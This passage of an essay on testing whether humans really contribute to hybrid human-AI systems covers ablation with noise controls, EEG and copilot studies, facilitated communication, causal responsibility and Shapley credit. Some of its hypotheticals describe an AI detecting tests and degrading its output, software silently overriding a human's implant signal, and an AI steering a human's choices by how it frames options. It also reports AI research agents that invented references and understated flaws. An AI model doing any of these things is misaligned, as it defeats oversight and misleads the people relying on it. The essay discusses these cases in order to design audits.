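Companies often keep their models' probabilities private, so Xie and colleagues also used two open models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, to score texts from other companies' models. The order came out as expected in every combination, with polishing scoring highest and writing from a subject lowest. This is good evidence that the method can rank texts. A human-contribution rule would need more than a ranking, because it would have to set a contribution floor, the level below which a system stops counting as a hybrid.

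When a report's minimum human share is near the required floor, the choice of model can decide whether it passes. Xie and colleagues set the limit *c* at 0.5496 for Llama-3 and 0.4155 for Mixtral, based on each model's results on a sample of real prompts. Suppose a report has an average surprisal of 1 unit per token under both models. Its minimum human share is then 45% with Llama-3 and 58% with Mixtral, so with a floor of 50%, the firm would fail with Llama-3 and pass with Mixtral. The regulator could name an official model, but firms would then learn what kind of text gets a high surprisal score from it.

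ResQu has a similar problem, because its formula includes everything the AI measured and worked out, as well as what the AI recommended. Suppose Ruth overrules the AI in 5% of cases, and these are exactly the cases where it reported the least confidence. An examiner who sees only the recommendations will calculate a share of 0.29. One who also sees the confidence figures can predict every decision she makes, and will calculate a share of zero.

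The second examiner follows the formula more faithfully, but taking that approach further creates a new error. A modern AI may calculate millions of numbers for each bridge, while Ruth makes a few hundred decisions a year. Some combination of those numbers will match her decisions by chance, and an examiner who finds it will wrongly conclude that she contributed nothing.

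## Removing or replacing the human: ablation tests

A formula applied to old decisions can only estimate what would have happened without Ruth. In an ablation test, the examiner runs the system without her to see what happens. The result depends heavily on what takes her place.

### Running each case three times

The examiner first draws a random sample of the firm's past commissions, because the firm could otherwise pick the bridges on which Ruth worked hardest. The examiner then uses the same AI version, settings and data in every run, and counts only differences in features the regulator has listed as material.

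Each commission then runs three times: with Ruth's recorded input, with the same input again, and with a substitute input. The repeat is needed because many AI systems answer the same request differently each time. In an invented example, the repeat changes 10 of 200 bridges and the substitute changes 60. The AI's own variability accounts for about 10 of the 60 changes, so Ruth's input accounts for about 50.

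Finally, engineers who don't know which run produced which bridge score them all for quality. Counting the changed bridges tests whether the human caused a difference, and comparing the scores tests whether the human improved the bridges.

Recorded input works badly when Ruth and the AI take turns. If the examiner replaces her first choice, the AI may develop a different design, and her later note to move the ramp left may not fit it. The examiner can instead replace all her input on a commission, or test one step at a time, starting each run from the point the real project had reached. Testing single steps gives cleaner comparisons but misses how an early choice affects everything after it.

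### What to put in her place

| Substitute input | What it preserves | What a difference from Ruth's results shows |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | The system needs a signal of some kind |
| Constant approval | The expected signal | Ruth does more than approve |
| Random noise | The amount and type of input | The content of her input matters |
| Her input from another case | Her habits and preferences | She responds to the case in front of her |
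| Another qualified person | Human judgement | It matters that the person is Ruth |

The crudest test replaces Ruth's signal with silence. A firm could program its AI to stop whenever her signal disappears, and silence would then change every bridge even if she had approved everything. Replacing her signal with constant approval keeps the AI running, so a bridge changes only if Ruth did something other than approve.

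Noise should match the real input in amount and type. If Ruth rejects 10% of designs, the noisy version should reject 10% at random. Tom's case shows why the test should also score quality. He rejects a design whenever his die shows a six. If the examiner rolls another die in his place, the two dice disagree about 28% of the time (2 × 1/6 × 5/6), so about 28% of the bridges change, but the average quality stays the same.

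Swapping Ruth's input on one bridge for her input on another preserves her habits. If she asks for a ramp every time, the swapped input includes that request and the bridge still gets a ramp. The difference between the designs produced with noise and with swapped input therefore reflects her general preferences, while the difference between those produced with swapped and real input reflects her attention to this site.

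Replacing Ruth with another engineer tests whether the firm needs her in particular or just needs somebody in her job. If the other engineer's bridges are different but equally good, either engineer would satisfy a rule meant to keep people employed, but the choice between them still matters if the rule is meant to keep a particular person's values in charge.

### Brain signals and noise

Skipping the noise test has misled researchers who decode brain signals. EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and several groups have built models that are supposed to turn EEG into text. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined this approach using recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained language models on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each on both.

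The next table gives the results for the BART model. The score is roughly the percentage of the model's words that also appear in the correct sentence. With "teacher-forcing", a common shortcut, the tester supplies the correct previous words before the model predicts each new one. No real user could do this, since the system is meant to find out what the words are.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score with teacher-forcing |
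|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

Teacher-forcing nearly tripled the scores. The version that had never received a brain signal scored highest in both columns. Another model, T5, did slightly better on EEG than on noise (16.64 against 15.42), but a version trained and tested on noise reached 15.54. When someone read that a film was "not a particularly good" one, BART without teacher-forcing produced a sentence about a man's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

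A similar leak could make Ruth look useless. If the AI still has the finished drawings of an old bridge in memory, it can reproduce her choices without her, and replacing her will seem to change nothing. The examiner therefore has to erase her answers to the sampled cases before the test. Whether to erase everything else the AI has learned from her depends on whether the law gives credit for standing instructions.

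Jo and colleagues later recommended testing without teacher-forcing and using noise with the same dimensions as the real recordings, according to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025).

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models. On the older recordings they could not distinguish EEG from noise either. But they suspected that the recordings were the problem, because one person's EEG for the same sentence varies from day to day. They made new recordings of two people silently repeating sentences over eight days, with four or sixteen repetitions of each sentence. They also measured how closely the model's output correlated with a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning, instead of counting matching words.

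With both the new measure and the new recordings, all eight models scored higher on EEG than on noise. One model scored 14.92% on EEG and 5.96% on noise. Neither change was enough by itself. With the new measure on the old recordings, the same model scored 5.98% on EEG and 5.96% on noise. With the old word-matching score on the new recordings, it scored 14.36 on EEG and 14.18 on noise.

The signal is still weak, since the best correlation was about 17%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence to approach the quality of machine translation. Adding training sentences from outside the test set did not improve the results, so the models may mostly be recognising familiar sentences.

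An examiner who finds no difference between Ruth and noise must therefore consider whether the test could have found one. A simple check is to run the test on someone whose contribution is already known. For example, the examiner could ask an engineer to reject every bridge with a lift, then see whether the test detects the engineer's contribution.

### A robotic arm with a copilot

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported on a shared-autonomy system, in which a person and an AI control a cursor or robotic arm together. The person wears an EEG cap, software turns the signals into movements, and an AI copilot infers the person's goal and helps. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes tests with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. The copilot raised the paralysed participant's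 hit rate on cursor targets 3.9-fold. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* also covers this result.

He also used the arm to pick up a block and place it on a target. He succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it, according to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). With the copilot, the other three participants went from 10 to 25 successes in 32 trials, from 3 to 8 in 16, and from 12 to 30 in 32.

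These comparisons remove the copilot and keep the human, so they measure what the copilot adds. To measure what the person adds, researchers would keep the copilot and replace the brain signals with noise or with signals from another trial. The supplementary results include runs with and without the copilot, but no runs of the copilot without real brain signals.

Such a run would be informative because the copilot automated much of the task. The arm picked up or put down a block automatically once it came within 2.54 cm of a suitable place, and an arm drifting at random would sometimes come that close. With four blocks and four targets, there were 16 possible pairs. If each trial called for one particular pair, and random drift was equally likely to produce any of them, about two of 32 trials would succeed by chance. The paralysed participant succeeded in ten, so his signals probably had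 a substantial influence on which blocks and targets were chosen. But some blocks may be easier to reach by accident than others, and only a noise run would show how much that affects the number of chance successes.

The UCLA team checked whether their decoder was following the user's gaze, since scalp electrodes also pick up eye movements. In one training task, a prompt such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions, so gaze direction did not reveal which movement the person was attempting. The researchers then tried to work out the prompt's position from the decoder's internal state and did not consistently beat chance (12.5%). A regulator might want a similar check on Ruth's implant, to find out whether it reads her decisions or only her reactions.

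The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. He also warns, in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, that the study is a proof of concept with a single patient. Noise runs would be a good test of his view about control.

### Control settings

Some shared-autonomy systems blend the two sets of commands:

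*movement* = *w* × *human's command* + (1 − *w*) × *AI's command*

The weight *w* can be very different from the human's share of the control. Suppose the human steers left at 1 cm per second, the AI steers right at 3 cm per second, and *w* is 0.7. The human contributes 0.7 cm per second to the left and the AI 0.9 to the right, so the arm moves right. Now suppose *w* is 0.1, but the AI always steers toward whichever block the human first pointed at. The human has chosen the goal, despite having little influence on the path.

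An examiner should therefore run the ablation test at the firm's normal settings and prevent the firm from changing them between runs, because small adjustments can affect the results. In four of the paralysed participant's seven trials with a sequence of blocks, the UCLA arm had a lower top speed and a stricter rule for when to grasp or release. In two of those four, it failed to put down a block even though it had come close enough to the target.

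### Taking human checks out of research

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, removed people from a hybrid system that does social science research. AI agents propose a question, analyse a dataset and draft a paper. A human must approve the question, the method and the publication, at three points called gates. In the main experiment, 16 of 100 runs with gates had critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that the data did not support, compared with 72 of 100 runs without gates.

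That difference does not measure the human contribution, because the version with gates also used fixed code for its calculations, while the other let the AI write the code. A smaller experiment separated the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Without fixed code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

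With fixed code, failures rose from 4 to 7 without the gates. This is weak evidence that the gates help, because if they did nothing and 11 of the 40 runs were bound to fail, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in their favour about 24% of the time. Pooling both rows gives 13 failures in 40 runs with gates and 21 in 40 without, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive.

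The scoring also favours the humans. If a gatekeeper refuses to publish a paper because of a design flaw, the run counts as a success. A gatekeeper who found a flaw in every paper would therefore have had no failures, despite publishing nothing. Even refusing 43% of papers at random would cut a failure rate of 35% to 20%.

The gatekeepers may well have done better than random refusal. In one run, a statistical check showed that the study's key assumption was false. The AI's early drafts understated the problem, and the human in charge eventually refused publication. But Zhu and colleagues did not record how long gatekeepers spent on a decision or what they looked at. Adding runs with random refusals, at the same rate as the human ones, would have shown how much the gatekeepers' judgement contributed.

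### Facilitated communication

The most thorough tests of who is really contributing come from a partnership between two people. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised the method for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that make it hard to communicate. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) recounts that people who had never spoken seemed to type meaningful sentences and even long reports. The facilitators usually said they contributed nothing to the messages.

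Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, became interested in the method in 1991 and eventually used it with 25 people with autism. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues then ran an experiment they expected to support the method. They chose the 12 most competent typists and nine facilitators who firmly believed in it. Nine of the typists regularly produced full sentences or held long conversations with a facilitator's help, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method.

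The typists looked at pictures of familiar objects and tried to type what they saw. In some trials, only the typist saw a picture. In others, the typist worked without physical help. In the rest, the typist and the facilitator each saw a picture that the other could not see, and the two pictures could be the same or different.

Judges unfamiliar with the method scored 180 trials and found no clearly correct label for the typist's picture. When the typist and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture, according to the study's abstract, reproduced by SUNY Cortland. For example, if the typist saw a cup and the facilitator saw a shoe, the typed word might be "shoe" but was never "cup".

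The facilitators had not realised that they were choosing the words, and the results devastated them. Wegner and colleagues investigated how people could make this mistake. In one experiment, they asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students got 82% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones right, so they could not stop themselves from using what they knew. In later experiments, students answered for a partner by trying to sense the partner's finger movements. The partner worked for the researchers and never heard the questions. The students still did better on easy questions, and often gave the partner credit for the answers.

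Ruth could make the reverse mistake. If her implant sends a vague signal and the AI completes it, she may sincerely believe she made the whole decision. Her testimony and that of colleagues who watch her work would then be as unreliable as the facilitators'.

Other researchers repeated the test in different forms. Eberlin and colleagues (1993) screened facilitators from the questions and found no unexpected literacy in any of 21 people, even after 20 hours of training. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same critical website, includes a 1995 experiment with seven people and a 2014 experiment with eleven, neither of which found valid communication. In another 1995 experiment, two of eight people seemed to pass on some messages, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations. A 1998 experiment replaced the facilitator with a mechanical hand support, and none of the six participants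 could type with it.

Test pressure alone is a poor explanation for the failures, though defenders of the method argue that it may make it hard for people with autism to find words. The 2014 experiment took place in familiar surroundings with familiar staff, and the answers were correct when the facilitators knew them. In a 1996 case study, one person passed no messages through facilitated typing but was 100% accurate with picture cards.

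In one case on the list, messages typed with two facilitators accused a father of sexual abuse, and he had to spend six months away from his son. Researchers then tested the son and found that his answers were correct only if the facilitator knew them.

### Private information

The picture trials are a strong test of authorship because each typist had information that the facilitator lacked. If the name of a hidden picture had appeared on the page, it would almost certainly have come from the typist. Luck is also easy to rule out, because with 100 equally likely pictures, a guesser would name one correctly 1% of the time and three in a row one time in a million.

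An examiner could test Ruth in the same way. For each of ten imaginary sites, the examiner tosses a coin to decide which riverbank floods, and tells Ruth in a room that the AI cannot monitor. The AI's own files do not mention flooding. If Ruth works normally and all ten bridges allow for floods on the correct bank, the information must have come through her, since the chance of ten lucky guesses is 1 in 1,024. For a harder test, the examiner could add a false flood report to the AI's files and see whether the design follows Ruth or the report.

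Casey Harrell's speech implant has passed something close to this test. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that when researchers showed him words on a screen and asked him to say them, the system decoded more than 99% correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A language model could not have achieved this by guessing, as long as the decoder had no other access to the words on the screen.

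A test that uses private information proves that a message got through, but passing on a message requires no judgement. Tom could get full marks by repeating what the examiner told him about the floods. The test also shows only what a person can contribute under special conditions, so it works best alongside reruns of ordinary cases, which show whether her input usually makes a difference.

### How many cases to test

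Suppose Ruth's input changes 2% of the firm's decisions and the AI is perfectly repeatable. The chance that a single random case shows no change is 0.98, and the chance that *n* cases all show no change is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, this must fall to 0.05 or less. In general, if the human changes a fraction *p* of decisions, the number of cases needed is:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

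With *p* = 0.02, the answer is 148.3, so the examiner needs 149 cases.

| Decisions the human changes | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one change |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One changed decision shows only that the person sometimes matters, not how often or whether she improves the results. If the examiner sees no changes in 149 cases, the person could still be changing up to about 2% of decisions.

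The examiner needs a much larger sample if the AI gives different results on identical runs. Suppose identical runs disagree in 2% of cases, and replacing Ruth's input raises this to 4%. If the result for a single bridge changes, the AI's own variation could be the cause. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the examiner would need roughly 1,100 cases with identical reruns and another 1,100 with Ruth's input replaced.

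The version of Ruth who stops one dangerous bridge per thousand designs is the hardest to test. If her firm designs 50 bridges a year, it would take about 60 years to produce the 2,995 cases in the last row. The examiner could speed this up by planting dangerous designs among the ordinary ones. If Ruth catches 18 of 20 planted designs, and the AI misses one such fault in every thousand real designs, she probably prevents about 0.9 dangerous bridges per thousand.

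This estimate depends on the planted faults resembling the real ones. An examiner can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, but Ruth may be most valuable when something unexpected happens. She might also recognise the planted designs, or read more carefully because she knows they are coming. Removing her will also show no change if the AI would have caught the same fault anyway (overdetermination).

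### Testing a hybrid that is in use

An examiner should copy the signals from a person's implant and run the test on a duplicate of the software, so that the person can keep talking. Harrell used his implant for more than 3,800 hours, to talk to his family and friends and keep a full-time job. Cutting off his signals would stop him from speaking through it, and replacing them with noise might make it say words he didn't choose in the middle of a conversation.

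Replaying a person's recorded signals through a copy of the system cannot show how the person would have reacted to what the copy does. Suppose the cursor drifted right during the recording and the person steered left to correct it. If the copy drifts left instead, the same correction will make the error worse, and the person will look less capable than they are. Short runs reduce this problem because the two versions have less time to diverge. Longer tasks would need a live session, which the person would have to agree to and be able to stop at any time.

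The AI may also behave differently if it can tell that the human is missing. It might become more cautious and ask for help, or do work it would normally leave to Ruth. A firm could program it to produce poor designs whenever her signal looked artificial, which would make her seem indispensable. The examiner can make substitutes harder to detect by inserting them at random moments, matching the timing and format of her real signals, and telling neither the firm nor the AI which cases are tests. The examiner would also need to repeat the test after major updates.

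Secretly replacing the human's input is safe only if somebody can intercept the results. When the task is to design a footbridge, the examiner can discard the altered design before anyone builds it. When the task is to operate the lifting bridge over the canal, the substitute input should go to a simulator, because random input to the real controls could raise the deck while someone is on it.

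## Sharing credit when either part would have been enough

Ruth spends a week reviewing eight designs for a footbridge and picks the third. If she had been ill that week, the AI would have picked the same one. An examiner who reruns the commission without her gets the same bridge, so she gets no credit under the ablation test, even though she made the decision.

Philosophers call it *pre-emption* when one cause produces the result and another would have produced it if the first had not. In *overdetermination*, both causes act and either would have been enough, as when Ruth and the AI both notice a crack and order the bridge closed. Ablation, which removes one part at a time to see whether the result changes, gives neither of them any credit, although the bridge would have stayed open if neither had acted.

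### Jones, Black and the backup AI

Philosophers long assumed that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used pre-emption to argue that this is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. Black watches for signs of what Jones is about to decide, and would force him to change his mind if he were about to decide against it. But Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

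Jones could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as if Black had never been there, because Black played no part in what happened. He suggests a replacement principle, under which people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. He also notes that a machine could take Black's place.

The AI that would have picked the third design is in much the same position as Black. Frankfurt's reasoning therefore suggests a test that reverses the usual ablation by switching off the AI's backup choice and keeping Ruth's input. If the town gets the same bridge by the same steps, the backup played no part.

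Some philosophers reply that Jones keeps a "flicker" of freedom, since he could have shown the sign that makes Black step in. Frankfurt answers, according to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, that such a sign is not a decision and has no moral significance of its own. Alvarez objects to the story itself in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, arguing that nothing could cause a person to perform an unavoidable action, given what we mean by acting. Others have built new versions of the story to meet criticisms, as in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998).

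A regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute, but should worry that a firm might build software that does what Black does. The software could watch Ruth's implant for signs that she is about to reject the AI's favourite, and change the signal before it arrives. As long as she agreed with the AI, her record would look like that of someone in full control. Frankfurt would hold her responsible for those choices, but she would have no authority, because she could never have obtained a different bridge. The examiner can test for this by asking her to choose against the AI in some cases and checking which bridge the system produces.

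### Finding the actual cause

Lawyers often ask whether a result would have happened *but for* a particular act, and ablation tests the same question by experiment. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause for cases in which the but-for test fails. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her, but her throw is clearly the cause.

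Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version of the definition, with three conditions. First, the supposed cause and the result must both have happened. Second, it must be possible to prevent the result by changing the supposed cause while holding some set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire but dropping one and sneezing cannot.

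To apply this to Ruth, we need four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *R* is whether Ruth picks the third design, *A* is whether the AI favours it, *F* is whether the AI's backup choice takes effect, and *B* is whether the town gets that design. The system works like this:

*F* = 1 if *A* = 1 and *R* = 0; otherwise *F* = 0

*B* = 1 if *R* = 1 or *F* = 1; otherwise *B* = 0

Ruth picked the design and the backup did nothing, so *R* = 1, *A* = 1, *F* = 0 and *B* = 1. If we change only *R* to 0, the backup takes effect and the town still gets the design, which is why ablation detects no effect. But *F* was actually 0, so the definition lets us hold it at 0. If we then change *R* to 0, *B* becomes 0, so Ruth's choice was a cause. The AI's preference was not a cause, because if we change *A* to 0, Ruth still picks the design, whichever other facts we hold fixed.

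Earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator suppose that other facts had been different, which gave too much credit to people who guard against things that never happen. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to use the poison. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because it would have been decisive if there had been poison. A firm could use the same reasoning to say that its reviewer caused the safety of every safe bridge, even when the AI's original design was safe. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, along with the assassin's change of heart.

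### Two keys

Suppose Ruth and the AI each turn a key in the firm's approval system. If the system needs both keys, each turn is a cause of the approval, even by the but-for test. If either key is enough, neither turn passes that test, but under Halpern's 2015 definition the two turns together are the cause, and each is part of it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. Something that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, it is:

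*degree of responsibility* = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this one. When the system needs both keys, the result already depends on Ruth's, so *k* = 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. When either key is enough, the AI's key would first have to stay unturned, so *k* = 1 and her degree is 1/2. (Chockler and Halpern use an earlier version of the definition, under which each key is a cause by itself.)

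Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. If Ruth voted on bridges alongside ten AI reviewers, her degree would be 1/6 when they all agreed with her and 1 when they split evenly, even if she thought equally hard both times.

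These numbers do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 2 for two keys that are both necessary, and to 11/6 for eleven unanimous voters. A tax office could therefore use them to decide whether Ruth mattered, but not to divide a bill between her and the AI.

A person's degree of responsibility also depends on how the investigator describes the system. In the bottle example, Suzy's degree is 1 if the description includes the possibility that Billy throws and misses, but 1/2 if it treats his aim as perfect. Similarly, Ruth's degree in the backup case depends on whether the description includes the possibility that the backup fails.

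Adding a variable can have an even larger effect. If we add a variable for "the AI turned its key and Ruth did not" to the system in which either key is enough, then by an argument Halpern makes about a forest fire, Ruth becomes the only cause of the approval, and the AI is not even part of a cause. Adding a variable for "Ruth turned her key and the AI did not" would instead make the AI the only cause. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. But a firm that needs Ruth to count would choose the variable that favors her, so the regulator should write the model and admit only variables that correspond to real events in the system.

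Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a firm gave ten employees approval buttons and connected only one, the other nine would be nominal humans, however carefully they read the files. A human-contribution rule should therefore use responsibility rather than blame, which is better suited to disciplinary hearings.

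Blame may also depend on duties. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which the AI decides easy cases and refers uncertain ones to a person. If the AI wrongly decides a case without referring it, they hold the AI and the designers of the referral mechanism responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake, because they think an AI should always consider whether to ask.

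### Dividing a score between Ruth and the AI

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a joint result among the members of a team so that the shares add up to the whole. Each member's share is the average amount that member adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers score the firm's bridges out of 100. The AI alone scores 90, Ruth alone scores 50, and the two together score 92. With neither, the score is 0. Ruth adds 50 if she is counted first and 2 if she is counted after the AI, so her Shapley value is the average, (50 + 2) / 2 = 26. The AI adds 90 if it is counted first and 42 if it is counted second, so its value is 66.

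| Method | Ruth | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| Shapley value | 26 | 66 | 92 |

Removal leaves 48 of the 92 points unassigned, because Ruth and the AI can both do much of the same work. The general formula for any number of members is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *φᵢ* is the value for member *i*, *n* is the size of the team, and *v* is the score. The sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of members in *S*. With two members, each of the two possible groups has a weight of 1/2.

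The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that meets four conditions set out in *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026). The shares must add up to the total. A member who never adds anything must get nothing. Members who always add the same amount must get equal shares. If you combine two projects, each member's share must be the sum of their shares in the two. Doron-Arad and Mossel think this last condition is harder to defend, since projects may depend on each other.

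The next table gives Ruth's credit for a joint decision worth 1 point.

| Method | Either key is enough | Both keys are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Programmers who train AI systems in groups face the same difficulty. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) compares removal with the Shapley value for a model that makes several attempts at a problem. When several successful attempts follow the same reasoning, removing any one of them leaves the group's result unchanged, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them.

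### Which number a regulator needs

Removal measures what the firm would lose if Ruth left and the AI stayed, so 2 is the relevant number if lawmakers want people to be needed enough to bargain with their employers.

The Shapley value is better for dividing a total into shares. If the government wanted to tax only the AI's part of the firm's income, it could treat 66/92, or about 72%, as the AI's. Courts already do something similar with damages. Douer and Meyer explain that under a doctrine called comparative responsibility, courts split damages among several parties in proportion to what each contributed to the harm.

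Neither 2 nor 26 is much use to people who want to keep human values in charge, because both measure the quality of the bridges, not who chose them. Halpern's definition is more relevant because, under it, Ruth's choice can count as the cause even if the AI would have built an equally good bridge.

The Shapley value also has a serious weakness as a test for nominal humans, because it gives people credit for work they could do but don't. Tom, the engineer who never opens a file, could score 50 if he had to design a bridge alone. With the AI, he does nothing, and the pair score 90. His Shapley value is (50 + 0) / 2 = 25, or 28% of the total, the same share as Ruth's. A firm could therefore pass a Shapley test by hiring good engineers and giving them no work.

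The examiner could try to fix this by counting only the work each person submitted. Tom's solo score and Shapley value would then both be 0. But if Ruth's work is choosing among the AI's designs, her choices are worth nothing without the designs, so her solo score would also be 0 and her Shapley value would fall from 26 to 1. The calculation is more useful when each part produces something that stands by itself, such as a chapter of a report.

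Averaging can also hide rare but important acts. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) tested several ways of assigning credit within teams of AI agents. Removal was better at identifying decisive moves, while Shapley-style estimates spread credit to steady, routine behaviour such as integrating other agents' comments. A regulator who wants to know whether Ruth stops the one dangerous bridge in a thousand would prefer removal for the same reason, as long as the AI would not have stopped the bridge too.

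### A reward for worse bridges

Doron-Arad and Mossel studied what happens when people can choose how to produce a result and want as much credit as possible. Suppose Ruth can either draw a bridge herself, which would score 50, or use the AI's design, which would score 90. The Shapley value gives her all 50 points if she draws the bridge and nothing if she uses the AI's design unchanged, so she gets the most credit by giving the town the worse bridge.

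They proved that this problem affects not only the Shapley value but every method in which the shares add up to the total, people who could never have contributed get nothing, and overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when counted together. All such methods must ignore the routes Ruth could have taken but did not, so for some projects they give her the most credit for the worst option, which can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best.

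The regulator can avoid this problem by dropping the condition on overlapping contributions, for example by dividing the score equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route. Ruth would get 25 points for her own design and 45 for using the AI's, so she would prefer the better bridge. But the test would be even easier for Tom, who could have drawn a bridge and would get half the points even if he didn't.

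In this example, choosing the AI's design does not count as a contribution. If the regulator gave Ruth credit for recognising the better design, she would have less reason to draw a bad one. The regulator would then need to know whether she had really compared the two designs.

### An AI that knows what Ruth would choose

An AI that works with Ruth for years can learn to act as her backup. Suppose its top choice matches hers on half of the commissions in her first year and on 99% by her tenth, while Ruth works just as hard throughout. Removing her live input would change 50 bridges in 100 in the first year but only 1 in 100 in the tenth, so she looks more like a nominal human as the AI gets better at serving her. Her information share under the ResQu formula would also fall towards zero.

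The examiner can investigate by also removing what the AI has learned from Ruth. In another invented example, an AI with no record of her chooses the bridge she wants in 40 of 100 cases.

| What the system has | Bridges that match Ruth's wishes |
|---|---|
| Neither her record nor her live input | 40 |
| Her record only | 99 |
| Her live input only | 100 |
| Both | 100 |

Removing Ruth's live input reduces the number of matches by 1, and removing her record doesn't reduce it at all, but removing both reduces it by 60. This is overdetermination again, except that both sufficient causes come from Ruth. If the regulator wants to separate them, the Shapley value gives 30.5 of the 60 matches to her live input and 29.5 to her record.

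Whether the record should count depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to keep human values in charge, it would be strange to penalise Ruth because the AI predicts her choices well. If the aim is to keep people in work that needs them, the record counts against her, because the firm could dismiss her and keep the record, and the town would still get 99 of the 100 bridges she would have chosen.

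Even for people who care about values, an old record has limits, because Ruth may change her mind about ramps and the AI will eventually face choices she never considered. The firm could also copy the record into 500 systems and say that Ruth governs all of them. One compromise is to count stored input only while she can inspect and correct it and it still predicts her choices. To test the predictions, the examiner could give her a sample of new commissions and have her choose before she sees the AI's ranking. If the AI predicts 95 of 100 choices, its record is still a good guide to her wishes, but if it predicts only 60, the firm should not describe the other 40 bridges as hers.

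Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, simulated something similar with a very simple artificial user and machine. In one simulation, the information the two shared rose at first and then fell. They explain that the machine responded to the user just long enough to learn to predict them, then settled into a routine of its own. The sample of new commissions could mislead for the same reason, because an AI that no longer responds to Ruth can keep matching her until she changes. However, Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose settings that made the machine depend strongly on its own past state, and they had not yet calibrated the model with data from real people.

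### When the AI gets its own preference back

The AI can also influence Ruth's choice. Suppose the AI favours a concrete bridge. It shows Ruth all eight designs without ranking them, but draws the concrete one in sunshine and the rest in rain. Ruth picks the concrete one, and the AI records that she likes concrete.

Most of the tests would overrate her. If the examiner replaces her choice with a random one, seven bridges in eight will change on average. Under Halpern's definition, her choice is a cause of the bridge. It is also a real decision, in the sense that a different choice would have given the town a different bridge. Replacing her with a rule that always approves the design the AI would have chosen would reveal the problem, but the examiner would need to know which design that was, and the AI never indicated one.

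The AI's record of Ruth's wishes is then unreliable too. After ten years of sunny concrete, it may predict her choices almost perfectly because it has shaped her taste. Asking her to choose before she sees the AI's ranking does not solve this, because her taste has already changed.

### Comparing the two directions

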